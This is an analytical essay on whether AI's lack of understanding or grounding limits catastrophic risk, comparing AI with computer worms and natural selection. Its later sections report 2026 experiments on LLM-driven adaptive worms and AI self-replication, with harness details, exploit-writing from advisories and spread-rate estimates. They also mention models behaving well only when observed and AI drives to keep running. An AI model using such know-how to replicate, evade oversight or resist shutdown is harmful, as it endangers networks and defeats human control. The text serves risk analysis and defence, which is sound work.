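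The competence version of the argument predicts that a system will do well where its task resembles its training and fail, often without noticing, where success depends on something nobody wrote down. Long plans would suffer most. For example, a planner that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete a thirty-step plan about 4 per cent of the time if any failure ruins the plan (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If the planner notices each failure and gets a second try with the same odds, each step works 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 74 per cent of the time.

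The second figure assumes that the two tries are independent, which a critic has good reason to dispute. A planner that makes random errors will probably succeed on the second try, but one that misunderstands how a laboratory or a power station works will tend to repeat its mistake, and may attribute the failure to bad luck. If present AI lacks this kind of knowledge, its plans would fail in unfamiliar conditions even if its average error rate looked low.

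Mitchell's argument differed from Searle's. When Narayanan asked her whether AI systems really think, she doubted that the question was meaningful, because words like "thinking" have no scientific definition. She also had reasons to doubt catastrophe that did not depend on the machine's limits. In 2023 she argued that layers of institutions and technologies protect society against sudden shocks. The only scenario she found plausible was a malicious person using AI, but she did not believe AI would give such a person a new way to destroy humanity.

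Evidence about what AI systems can do goes out of date quickly. One of Mitchell's examples in 2023 was a newspaper report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, and had lied to the worker. She found that a person had suggested the hiring site and typed everything in, because the model had no web access. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were able to break out of a test environment and attack another company's systems. Mitchell also asked a chatbot for a picture of a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant and told her there was no elephant in it. The language model had passed the request to a separate image generator and could not see the result. By the time she and Narayanan spoke, Google and OpenAI had released models that made images themselves and did not seem to have the problem.

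Engineers had removed both limits by connecting models to things they could not previously see or use. Mitchell's claim about bodies is harder to settle that way, because web access does not give a model whatever is missing from the web. Only tests of physical competence can show how much those gaps matter.

LeCun, a Turing Award winner, agreed in 2023 that language models lacked essential components, including the ability to plan. He bet that systems that could reason and plan would replace them within five years. Because he expected people to build machines with the missing abilities, he needed other reasons to think those machines would be safe. He argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, and that engineers would not give machines that drive. He also expected engineers to develop the machines gradually, in closed environments where they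 could switch them off, and to abandon any design they could not make safe.

Whether language models are safe, on the other hand, depends heavily on whether LeCun is right about their limits. He said that if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, which he did not believe, the resulting systems would be "intrinsically unsafe". Someone who accepts that judgement but thinks language models can learn to plan should therefore be worried.

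### Goals of their own

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from the living cell. A cell's metabolism makes fats and proteins. Some of these form a membrane, which maintains the chemical conditions that proteins need to fold into working shapes, and the folded proteins run the metabolism. Each part depends on the others and helps to make them. Jaeger calls such a system *autopoietic*, or self-manufacturing. It has to keep working or it will fall apart, so it has the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. A bacterium swimming towards food is pursuing a goal of its own in this sense, although it has no thoughts. A program doesn't have to keep itself going in this way, since people can store it, delete it and load it again without harming it. Its goals come from whoever wrote it, trained it or uses it.

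Jaeger does not think a robot body would remove this difference. In a cell, the equivalents of software and hardware produce each other. Genes, for example, code for the enzymes that read genes. Engineers supply a robot's cameras and motors, along with the rules for turning signals into data and data into movement. Practice in the world might give a robot the experience Mitchell says is missing, but not the self-producing organisation of a cell.

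Unlike Searle, Jaeger draws conclusions about behaviour. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between *small worlds* and *large worlds*. In a small world, every problem is well defined, with a starting point, a target and a finite set of possibilities to search. Jaeger holds that algorithms are confined to small worlds, however vast. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they first have to work out what the problem is. He argues that no algorithm can do this, because it would have to identify what was relevant before it could search, which would take another search, and so on without end.

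He therefore expects algorithms to beat people at chess, complicated planning and scheduling, and long mathematical proofs. He expects them to fail when they have to choose their own goals, use common sense in context, deal with misleading information or look at a problem in a new way. He considers it "extremely unlikely" that an autonomous general AI will operate freely outside the computing environment its makers gave it, and he is more concerned about how narrow AI affects human behaviour.

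Jaeger's claim about goals gives little protection by itself. He accepts that algorithms pursue goals people give them and can choose among tasks without human direction. Someone could give an AI a destructive goal, or a harmless one worded so carelessly that pursuing it does harm. Jaeger also lists planning among the things algorithms do well.

The claim about large worlds may be a stronger reason to doubt that an algorithm could cause a catastrophe. People defending themselves would hide information, set traps and change the rules, and Jaeger expects algorithms to fail in those conditions. But his regress argument shows at most that no program can be certain of finding what is relevant in every case. A program could still find it often enough to do great harm. Bacteria cope because evolution gave them ways to tell food from poison, and training might give a program similar shortcuts. Jaeger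 replies that nothing matters to an algorithm, because it isn't alive. That may be true, but a goal that someone else supplies also makes some facts relevant and others not, as it does for an employee who doesn't care about the company.

### Which version could explain a worm's limits

If Slammer had been conscious and malicious, the same code would still have infected the same machines. A worm with no inner life that could find a new flaw whenever the old one stopped working would have spread much further. Consciousness makes no difference to the result in either case, so its absence cannot be what limited the damage. A follower of Searle cannot easily reply that a conscious worm would have behaved more cleverly, because Searle allowed that a program might match all of a person's outward behaviour without being conscious.

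A lack of competence could be the explanation. Slammer had no way to tell a patched server from an unused address. A worm with a working model of its targets could have detected that most of its attempts were failing and switched to another method. NotPetya did have a second method, using stolen passwords, but its developers had built it in.

Jaeger's account of small worlds could also explain the limit. He writes that an algorithm can affect the physical world only through people or through interfaces that someone else has provided. By analogy, a worm's exploit is its interface to other machines, and once a patch closes the flaw, a classic worm cannot make another. The part of his account about goals does not explain the limit, because Slammer reached nearly every machine it could infect even though its only goal, to copy itself, came from its author.

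Neither explanation covers limits that the malware's writers chose, such as aiming NotPetya at Ukraine. A simpler alternative to both is that worms got stuck because their code was fixed, which could be true whether or not they understood anything.

### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California argue that grounding does not require a body. If it did, the critic could rule out most present AI at once. Ma and Narayanan accept that grounding ties symbols to things outside them, but argue that those things need not be physical. A file that a program has deleted is gone whether or not the program predicted the loss, and an agent that works with files can learn from that.

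From five established definitions of intelligence they extract four abilities and ask what each requires:

- **Prediction** does not need grounding. Language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns alone.
- **Motivation** does, because an agent must rank some states of its environment as better than others, and patterns among symbols provide no such ranking.
- **Understanding causes** requires an agent to act and see what changes. The environment must have consistent rules but can be digital.
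- **Learning from experience** requires a way to value outcomes and a way to improve them. Programs have done both in chess and Go without a body.

They conclude that intelligence needs grounding and that a body is one way to get it. Their example is a language model with tools and a memory that runs on a server and uses the internet. Its task is to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It could sell code fixes or data processing, write small programs and charge for them, compare the returns and expand whatever paid best. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past checks designed to block bots, but only follows instructions, so all the ideas must come from the model.

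The argument is theoretical, and the claim that such an agent could match its human helper at arbitrarily complex tasks depends on someone building it "optimally". The proposed answer to the Chinese Room is that interaction solves the problem by letting a program act and learn from the results. This is close to the robot proposal that Searle had already rejected, and it does not address his main point. It is a stronger reply to Mitchell, because it addresses what a system can learn to do.

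Their disagreement with Jaeger is partly about words. He considers the ability to set one's own goals essential to general intelligence, while they treat it as a human trait and would call an obedient algorithm intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. They also argue that although every intelligent agent so far has been an organism, this doesn't show that future ones must be. They see survival as just a very hard goal in a complicated environment, and think a sufficiently hard goal in a digital environment could take its place.

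Ma and Narayanan agree with the critics that predicting text is not enough for intelligence and that an agent needs some link to a world outside its symbols, although they leave open whether text alone could provide one. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. But they argue that intelligence does not require physical intuition, since an agent in a digital environment can reach its goals without it.

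That reply defends their definition of intelligence, but a catastrophe might need the physical grounding they set aside. An agent could be well grounded in code, accounts and messages and know very little about how machinery fails or how a disease spreads. Stuxnet's builders could write software but still needed mock centrifuges to find out whether it would work. After Ma and Narayanan, a critic can no longer argue that AI lacks grounding simply because it lacks a body. The critic has to argue that a catastrophe would require physical knowledge. Even then, the agent in their example has a human helper, and helpers have bodies and know things about the physical world that they have never written down.

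## The reply that capability is enough

Some writers argue that the harm an advanced AI system can do depends on its abilities, whether or not those abilities amount to understanding. The same is true of Slammer, which would have infected the same machines if it had been conscious.

### Desires without experience

Searle argued that no program has real beliefs or desires, but he accepted that a program might match all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Even if he is right, such a program must contain something that plays the role a desire plays in a person, or its behaviour would not match. Häggström calls this a *z-desire*, borrowing from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody. The z stands for zombie, the philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing.

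A person may form a new desire, such as wanting Manchester United to win the league or wanting humanity wiped out. A computer duplicate of that person must be able to form the matching z-desires, including the one about humanity. Searle could deny this only by withdrawing his admission that such a duplicate is possible.

Nobody has built one, so Häggström adds an example from ordinary software. A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. It adjusts the numbers in its scoring formula by playing a great many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the changes that seem to win. It may end up giving a high score to positions that combine certain pawn structures with two rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns. It then tends to move both rooks there when those pawn structures appear, although no programmer told it to. It has formed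 a z-desire to double its rooks, which serves its z-desire to win, and its opponent has to deal with the rooks whether or not the desire is real.

Häggström applies this to Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine whose builders told it to make as many paperclips as possible. If the machine concluded that people would get in its way, it could form a z-desire to wipe them out, much as the chess program formed one about rooks. The chess program shows that training can give a machine an aim that nobody chose for it, which counts against Searle's claim that computers could not set out to kill on their own.

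The argument from the chess program to the paperclip machine depends on the machine being superintelligent. The chess program came to favour doubled rooks because they won practice games. The paperclip machine would have to foresee that people would interfere, and find a way to stop them, without thousands of practice runs. Häggström can fairly assume that ability when he argues with Searle, who objected to the idea that machines have motives, not that they could be competent. But Mitchell doubts that competence and therefore has no reason to grant the assumption.

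The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), draws the opposite lesson from chess. Chess programs have been getting stronger for decades, and those that outplay every grandmaster are no harder to control than the weak ones were. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The rook example suggests another source, since training can produce any preference that helps with the task. In chess, though, a preference for staying switched on would never help, because none of the program's moves affects the person who can switch it off. The record of chess programs is therefore good evidence that skill alone does not bring a desire for control, but much weaker evidence about systems that can act on the people running them.

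### The quality of decisions

Russell replied without discussing desires. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to a debate on the website Edge, he wrote that the main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". By quality he meant how well a system's actions can be expected to score on the measure its designers gave it. The danger is that this measure leaves out something people care about. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reproduced a passage in which Russell considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.

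For example, suppose a factory has 100 units of money to spend each week. It spends a on machines, b on labour and w on filtering its waste water, so a + b + w = 100. Its output is a × b. A program sets all three amounts, and its only objective is output, which depends only on a and b, so n is 3 and k is 2.

If the program spends w on filtering, it has 100 − w left for machines and labour. Output is highest when it splits that money evenly, so the most it can produce is ((100 − w)/2)². Spending 20 on filtering allows an output of 40 × 40 = 1,600, while spending nothing allows 50 × 50 = 2,500. Filtering costs money and adds nothing to the score, so even without any hostility toward the people downstream, the program sets w to zero and the waste goes into the river.

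A better optimiser does more damage here. The program reaches at least a fraction q of the maximum output only if ((100 − w)/2)² ≥ 2,500q, so w can be at most 100(1 − √q). A program that gets 64 per cent of the maximum may be spending up to 20 on filters, while one that gets 96 per cent can be spending only about 2.

Russell's "often" is an important qualification. The program underfunds the filters because they compete with production for money. If the objective had left out the colour of the walls, and every colour cost the same, the program would have no reason to choose an extreme one. The owners could also require it to spend at least 20 on filters. But such a rule protects only what they remembered to mention, and Russell thinks human values are very difficult to pin down.

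He added that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help with its assigned task. With a budget of 200, the factory could produce 10,000 units instead of 2,500, so a program that could raise its own budget would have a reason to do so.

The example gives the program the correct equation for how spending becomes output. In a real factory it would have to discover that relationship, and if it got it wrong, its decisions would be poor even by its own objective. Russell's argument shows what a competent system with the wrong objective might do, but not how a system becomes competent, which is the part that Mitchell and Brooks doubt.

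In a footnote to *Superintelligence* that MIRI quotes, Bostrom makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. He believed, against Searle, that it could, but considered this irrelevant to the book. MIRI illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle held that Deep Blue did not literally play chess because it was not conscious of playing. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. That person would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue brings about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it meets a definition of a chess player.

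In the same review, Searle wrote that if an artificial brain's inner processes are wrong, its behaviour is irrelevant. Hibbard replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle is right if the goal is to recreate a mind, because matching the behaviour isn't enough. But anyone trying to prevent harm needs to know about the behaviour, so Hibbard is right about that goal.

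The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose essay Russell was answering, thought that even the algorithm was a distraction. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI* he imagines cheap 3D-printed drones that kill people, first in the hands of teenagers or terrorists and then under the control of an AI. He argues that it makes no difference who or what controls the drones, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. With enough drones, even a random process could kill people. That is plausible until people respond. If they learn to jam the drones, a controller that detects the losses may switch to another method, which a random process would not do.

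### If understanding makes a difference, tests can find it

These replies create a dilemma for anyone who says that AI cannot be catastrophic because it lacks understanding. Two systems that would act identically in every possible situation would do the same harm, even if only one of them understood what it was doing. So if understanding never changes what a system does, lacking it does not limit the harm. If it does change what a system does, then systems with and without understanding would act differently in some situation, and people could in principle test for the difference, which would make understanding part of capability.

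The dilemma holds even if consciousness is useful. MIRI admits that an AI might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do or to model other minds, because nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve. If so, machines without it would plan badly, and tests of planning would reveal the weakness. If a machine without it planned well anyway, its lack of consciousness would no longer be a reason to feel safe.

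*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that an AI with good reason to believe it is not conscious would be safer. An AI that believed it was conscious might conclude that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's, and that killing all humans was morally correct. This is a prediction about how an AI's belief about its own consciousness would affect its behaviour. A conscious AI wrongly convinced that it had no experiences would presumably act in the same way as an unconscious one with the same conviction. Developers could test the prediction by training similar models with and without the belief and comparing their behaviour.

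Researchers already study situational awareness, another supposedly mental property, as a capability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a model's ability to report facts about itself, recognise its circumstances and adjust its actions. For example, a model might tell whether developers are testing it or customers are using it. An unconscious system with that ability might behave well only when someone was watching. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, calls the question of sentience "completely irrelevant" to the danger.

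That is a fair point about sentience, but it doesn't show that understanding, in the sense of competence, is irrelevant. Situational awareness also makes tests harder to rely on, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently elsewhere.

### Failures that tests miss

A grounding critic can accept the dilemma and reply that understanding matters because grounding makes a capability reliable. A system without grounding may have learned a shortcut that works on the test but fails in the world, so a high score is weak evidence that the system has the ability.

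*Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Jacob Browning and LeCun's claim that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. They are arguing about what such systems can do, so they accept that capability is what matters. Their claim does not cover systems that learn from images or from the results of their own actions.

Some of the best evidence for the critic comes from Russell, who described experiments on programs that recognise objects in photographs in an interview with Kurt Andersen for Aventine. In many cases a program did just as well when shown only a few pixels around the edge of the picture, with no part of the object in view. It had learned that certain background colours or textures went with certain objects. Russell thought people were "over interpreting the success of our systems", and warned that the same thing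 could happen with traffic lights and stop signs.

More tests of the same kind would not uncover this problem. A program with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a mistake (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a program that does pass them all probably has a lower failure rate. But this calculation applies only to cases like the ones in the test. If every stop sign in the test photographs has sky behind it, a program that relies only on the background can score 100 per cent and then miss nearly every sign in front of a brick wall.

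*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises a similar worry about AI systems that people breed by keeping the best variants. As these systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Müller and his colleagues see this as a reason to think AI is more dangerous, whereas the grounding critic sees hidden failures as a reason to think it is less dangerous.

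Both can be right, because a poorly grounded AI could be bad at planning a catastrophe and still cause serious accidents. If its plan to do harm relies on a false shortcut, the plan may fail, leaving people safer. But a failure may itself cause harm when the AI is driving a car or running a power grid.

The critic's answer succeeds against anyone who infers from high test scores that an AI could carry out a long plan in unfamiliar conditions. Defenders who say capability is enough have to show that the capability exists, and test it in conditions unlike those the system was trained on.

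The idea of grounding is a weaker reason to be confident that the capability is missing. Researchers discovered the shortcut in the photographs by running a different test, and the idea of grounding can suggest which tests to run, such as moving the object to a new background. If a system keeps passing as the conditions become less familiar, the critic's prediction loses support. A critic who insists that the system still lacks understanding, whatever it can do, is again describing a kind of understanding whose absence doesn't limit harm.

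A harmful system also doesn't always need to be reliable. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, it has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300, provided the attempts are independent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Repeated attempts help an attacker only if failures take little time or money and nobody notices them. They also help much less if every attempt fails for the same reason.

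### Natural selection

Natural selection is a stronger comparison than worms, because it has produced new ways of doing physical harm and adapted them to new conditions without understanding anything. It requires only that things copy themselves, that the copies differ in ways they pass on, and that those differences affect which copies survive and reproduce.

*Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), takes its title from a critic who complained in 1868 that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of wisdom. On Darwin's theory, the critic wrote, nobody needs to know how to make a perfect machine to make one. Dennett thinks this is what Darwin discovered, and that the mathematician Alan Turing made a similar discovery about computing. Before electronic computers, people did the calculations, and many of them had degrees in mathematics.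 Turing realised that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic was.

Dennett calls this *competence without comprehension*. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to know why the behaviour helps. A caddis fly larva's food sieve works much like a lobster trap. People who make lobster traps can explain the design, but nothing in the larva's brain represents the reasons for the sieve. In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of Dennett's work notes that the point also applies to people, who don't have to understand digestion to digest a meal.

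Pathogens show how harmful such competence can be. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), an announcement of an earlier paper by Müller and his colleagues, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. Smallpox is usually estimated to have killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, which is harm on a catastrophic scale, although it was spread over decades.

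Selection can also defeat countermeasures, even though no bacterium plans anything or changes its method. Suppose an infection consists of a million bacteria that a drug can kill and one that resists it. If each dose kills 99 per cent of the vulnerable bacteria, only about one of them is left after three doses. The resistant bacterium can then multiply into a population on which the drug has no effect. A worm whose copies all carry the same code has no such variation, so a patch that stops one copy stops them all.

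This shows that new, adaptive physical harm doesn't require a mind. It leaves open whether planning does, because selection has no goal and doesn't choose steps toward one. A grounding critic can still say that planners need understanding, but can no longer assume that only planners can adapt.

The critic can answer that selection is slow and gets its information from the world at every step. *Natural selection according to Darwin* quotes Darwin's description of selection as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation. This is a metaphor for a simple process in which organisms with harmful variations tend to leave fewer descendants. Boudry makes a related point about the virus that caused the Covid-19 pandemic, whose lineage had spent hundreds of millions of years under selection for its ability to spread in bats and other animals. The lineage was in contact with real hosts throughout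 that time, though no virus understood them.

The drug example supports the critic here too. Every dose tests the bacteria against the actual drug. If none had been resistant at the start, the same four doses would probably have ended the infection. In this sense, lineages acquire grounding through selection, coming to fit their surroundings even though no individual learns anything.

According to the HUN-REN announcement, AI could evolve much faster than organisms because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve their own design, instead of waiting for useful random mutations. That answers only part of the objection, because new versions still have to be tested. Testing an attack on a computer may take seconds, while testing a new virus takes as long as cells need to grow. Simulation could shorten the wait, but only if it is accurate, which requires knowledge of the physical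 world. The comparison with selection therefore supports fast adaptation more strongly in software than outside it.

People also control which AI systems survive and get copied, much as breeders do with animals. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich grant that superintelligent AIs competing and reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce outside human control. He expects an arms race without a permanent winner, as with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

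That is better evidence against extinction than against catastrophe, since smallpox never came close to ending the human species. A parasite also depends on its hosts to survive, whereas an AI that could maintain itself would not depend on people. MIRI instead compares AI to invasive species, which can drive competitors to extinction by taking their resources. Boudry acknowledges that early humans wiped out several species of large animals. But he points out that those humans were far more intelligent than their prey, whereas escaped AIs would also face AIs that people still controlled. His reassurance therefore depends on whether the escaped or the controlled AIs are more capable.

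### What the reply gives up

If the danger depends on capability, worms and trading programs prove only that understanding is unnecessary for some harm. MIRI's use of Knight Capital shows how much the example leaves unproved. It lists three assumptions behind Bostrom's argument:

- Faulty code can have consequences in the real world.
- Someone could write a general version of Deep Blue, able to work with arbitrary physical arrangements and not just chess positions.
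- A mismatch between what the programmers intended and what they wrote need not disable the system.

Knight's losses show that faulty code can have real consequences. They also slightly support the claim about mismatches, because the faulty program kept sending orders efficiently. But they don't support the assumption that a general planner is possible, because a planner has to track the results of its actions and adjust, and Knight's program did not even register that its orders had been filled. Without that assumption, the list describes an ordinary software failure.

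Natural selection shows that a process without understanding can produce adaptive physical harm. But it did so in living things, over a very long period of trial and error, so it is weak evidence that engineers can build a program with comparable abilities.

Dennett's phrase is harder to apply to advanced AI, because he thinks that as competence grows, insisting that it involves no comprehension at all becomes less persuasive. An AI able to plan a catastrophe might therefore understand a good deal, in the sense of competence. Defenders of the reply can accept this, because the reply doesn't require the machine to be ignorant. They then disagree with a critic like Mitchell mainly about whether machines have that competence or will get it.

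A defender who accepts this also has to count failures as evidence. The chatbots could not work out why they kept losing to Narayanan at rock-paper-scissors, and a dangerous planner would probably need that ability. The defender can't consistently dismiss that result as a quibble about "real" understanding. If a later model works out why it is losing, the critic has to count that as evidence too.

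## Whether worms were brittle because their code was fixed or because they understood nothing

Classic worms may have got stuck because their code was fixed and gave them nothing else to try, or because they understood nothing and could not work out what else to try. Both explanations fit everything Slammer and WannaCry did. A worm that includes a language model can help to distinguish between these explanations, because the model can write new code for each machine the worm reaches. If such a worm adapts, its builders have removed the brittleness even though nobody has settled whether language models understand anything.

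Changing a worm's code does not by itself make it less brittle. Malware writers have long made programs that scramble their own code with each copy so that security software won't recognise them, but the copies still break in by the same route. The old worms also could not use what they found on a machine to choose a different route. A critic can call that ability understanding, in the sense of competence, and say that worms were brittle because they lacked it, but must then accept that a program with the ability understands something.

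### The Toronto worm

A team based mainly at the University of Toronto built a worm of this kind and released it inside a sealed virtual network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 runs of seven days each. The network imitated a company's. Its 33 machines included servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices, and ran many versions of Linux and Windows. The worm started with no information about the machines or their weaknesses, and nobody helped it after launch.

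The worm used a language model that anyone can download and that can run on a single powerful graphics processor. When it took over a machine with such a processor, it installed a copy of the model. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to the machines that had the model. The worm therefore didn't depend on a company that could cut off its access.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. In the longest chain, it copied itself through seven generations of machines. The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure matches the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The worm took control of an average of 70 per cent of the 33 machines.

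WannaCry's exploit, EternalBlue, worked against one of the flaws the researchers had planted. A worm limited to EternalBlue would have infected only the machines with that flaw. The Toronto worm spread much further because its model could inspect a machine, guess its weak point and write an attack for it.

The worm could also use information that its model had not been trained on. As it ran, it read published security advisories for three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended, and turned them into working attacks. This is a small but clear case of acting correctly in a new situation, but it depended on other people's understanding, because somebody had already found and described each flaw.

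The worm also rewrote parts of its own code several times after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to. The researchers had assumed that software inside the virtual machines could not contain the worm, so they put every barrier outside the machines.

The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, a density that Guan and colleagues call artificial. A real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, and the experiment does not show how well the worm would find the few it could enter. No security software looked for it, and no administrators tried to remove it. People launched the worm, and computers outside the target network supplied its reasoning until it had taken over suitable machines inside. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide.

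David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly. That is a fair response to a demonstration that the parts work together, but no one yet knows how far such a worm would get against people fighting back.

### What people had written for it

A critic can object that much of the worm's apparent planning came from its authors. Guan and colleagues surrounded the model with a *harness*, ordinary software that controls what the model sees and when it may act. Small models on their own repeated attacks that had already failed, attempted later stages before completing earlier ones, and lost track of which machine they were connected to. Mitchell and Narayanan would recognise these as the errors of a system that can discuss a task fluently without keeping track of its own situation.

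The harness corrected for the model's weaknesses. It checked that the worm really had completed one stage before letting it begin the next, and it supplied reference material suited to the problem. It made the model abandon an approach after repeated failures, because otherwise the model would persist with one that could not work.

This last rule matters to the dispute because it means people had written some of the adaptive planning in advance. Guan and colleagues suggest that small models reason well enough and mainly lack information. That may explain why the reference material helped so much. It explains the repeated failures less convincingly, since a model that has just seen something fail already has the information it needs to stop trying it.

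Even so, the rule only determined when the model should give up on an approach. The model still had to generate the next one, and nobody had written an attack plan for each of the 33 machines. The rules restrained the model and made up for its poor memory. Together they did what neither could do alone, and the whole system's ability is what matters to anyone defending a network.

Single attempts still failed often. Guan and colleagues describe each copy's attacks as fragile and attribute the worm's success to the number of copies, which kept returning to difficult machines until one got in. The copies also shared passwords they had found on other machines, so later attempts could start with more information than earlier ones. Repeated attempts and shared passwords made up for unreliable planning, at least where failures had almost no consequences and nobody was watching.

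### A larger target and a slower worm

In the growth equation, adaptation mainly raises N, the number of machines that the worm can infect. An adaptive worm can infect any machine with at least one weakness that it can find and use, not just those with the particular flaw that a classic worm needs.

Suppose there are five common weaknesses, and each machine has an independent 10 per cent chance of having each one. A fixed worm that uses only one weakness can infect 10 per cent of the machines, while an adaptive worm that can use any of the five can infect 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). If everyone then patches the weakness the fixed worm relies on, that worm can infect no machines, but the adaptive worm can still infect 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Patching still reduces infections, but it protects a machine from the adaptive worm only if the machine has none of the other weaknesses.

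Advisories also have a different effect if a worm can read them. When a company announces a flaw and releases a patch, N falls as people install it. But if a worm can read the announcement and build an attack within days, N first rises to include every machine whose owner hasn't yet installed the patch. WannaCry's victims had had two months to install theirs. Halstead and Righetti's damage estimates leave out worms that rewrite themselves, so they don't account for this larger N.

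The spreading rate, β, has so far moved the other way. Slammer sent out thousands of copies a second because it didn't examine its targets, whereas the Toronto worm had to investigate each one. When nobody is cleaning machines, ln(I/(N − I)) in the equation rises at a constant rate of β. With N at 33, going from one infected machine to about 21 raises it from ln(1/32) to ln(21/12), an increase of about 4. Over seven days, that gives a β of roughly 0.6 a day.

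People can prevent an outbreak if they clean each machine, on average, within 1/β of its infection. That was about 12 seconds for Slammer and about an hour and three-quarters for WannaCry. For the Toronto worm, a rough estimate is 40 hours. If most of the spread took place early in the week, β was higher then and defenders would have had less time. Better models and faster hardware would further shorten the time available.

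So adaptation weakens patching, the defense that worked best against the old worms. It is currently slow enough to give people time to clean up, which they did not have against Slammer, but they would have to notice the worm first. Other copies of the worm can also retake a cleaned machine unless its owner finds and fixes the weakness.

### Whether the model can travel with the worm

A program that carries a language model is enormous for malware, whereas Slammer was 376 bytes. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thinks it isn't currently feasible for a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself.

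The study they were discussing came from Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its agents had to break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an openly available model there, along with the software around it. Success rates depended heavily on which model controlled the agent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, though both were copying an openly available model, not themselves. Among the open models, one with 122 billion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training) succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, and a newer one with 27 billion succeeded in 33 per cent.

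Every one of these models can write fresh code, so fixed code cannot explain why some failed more often than others. They differed in how well they chose and carried out the steps. This partly supports the competence version of the critic's argument, because ability did limit what the agents achieved. But machines of this kind have that ability to varying degrees rather than simply lacking it, and a small model can outdo a much larger one.

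Anthropic studied whether a model could spread among cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, instead of expensive processors (Zhou and Freeman, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 12 October 2026). A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, several of them presumably unfamiliar to it. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test, as did stronger models.

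Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a simplified test. The targets were eight emulated Android devices, each with a deliberately open connection. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It has 744 billion parameters and could not run on the devices, so it worked from a separate server and installed a far smaller model on each of them. No other open model that Anthropic tested could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, adds that the researchers removed some security steps from the tests.

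No model in the experiment therefore carried itself from device to device, because any model good enough to manage the spread was too big to move between devices. Unlike the limit on the old worms, this one comes from the amount of computing that competence currently requires, so it should weaken as small models improve. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think that working replicators could follow soon after. However, performance on a simplified test may not carry over to devices that their owners have secured.

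Even a successful replicator of this kind would be slow. Anthropic linked 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, to run a model with 26 billion parameters. Together they produced 0.39 *tokens* (words or parts of words) a second, according to Tom's Hardware. At that speed, a task requiring 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a doubling time of days.

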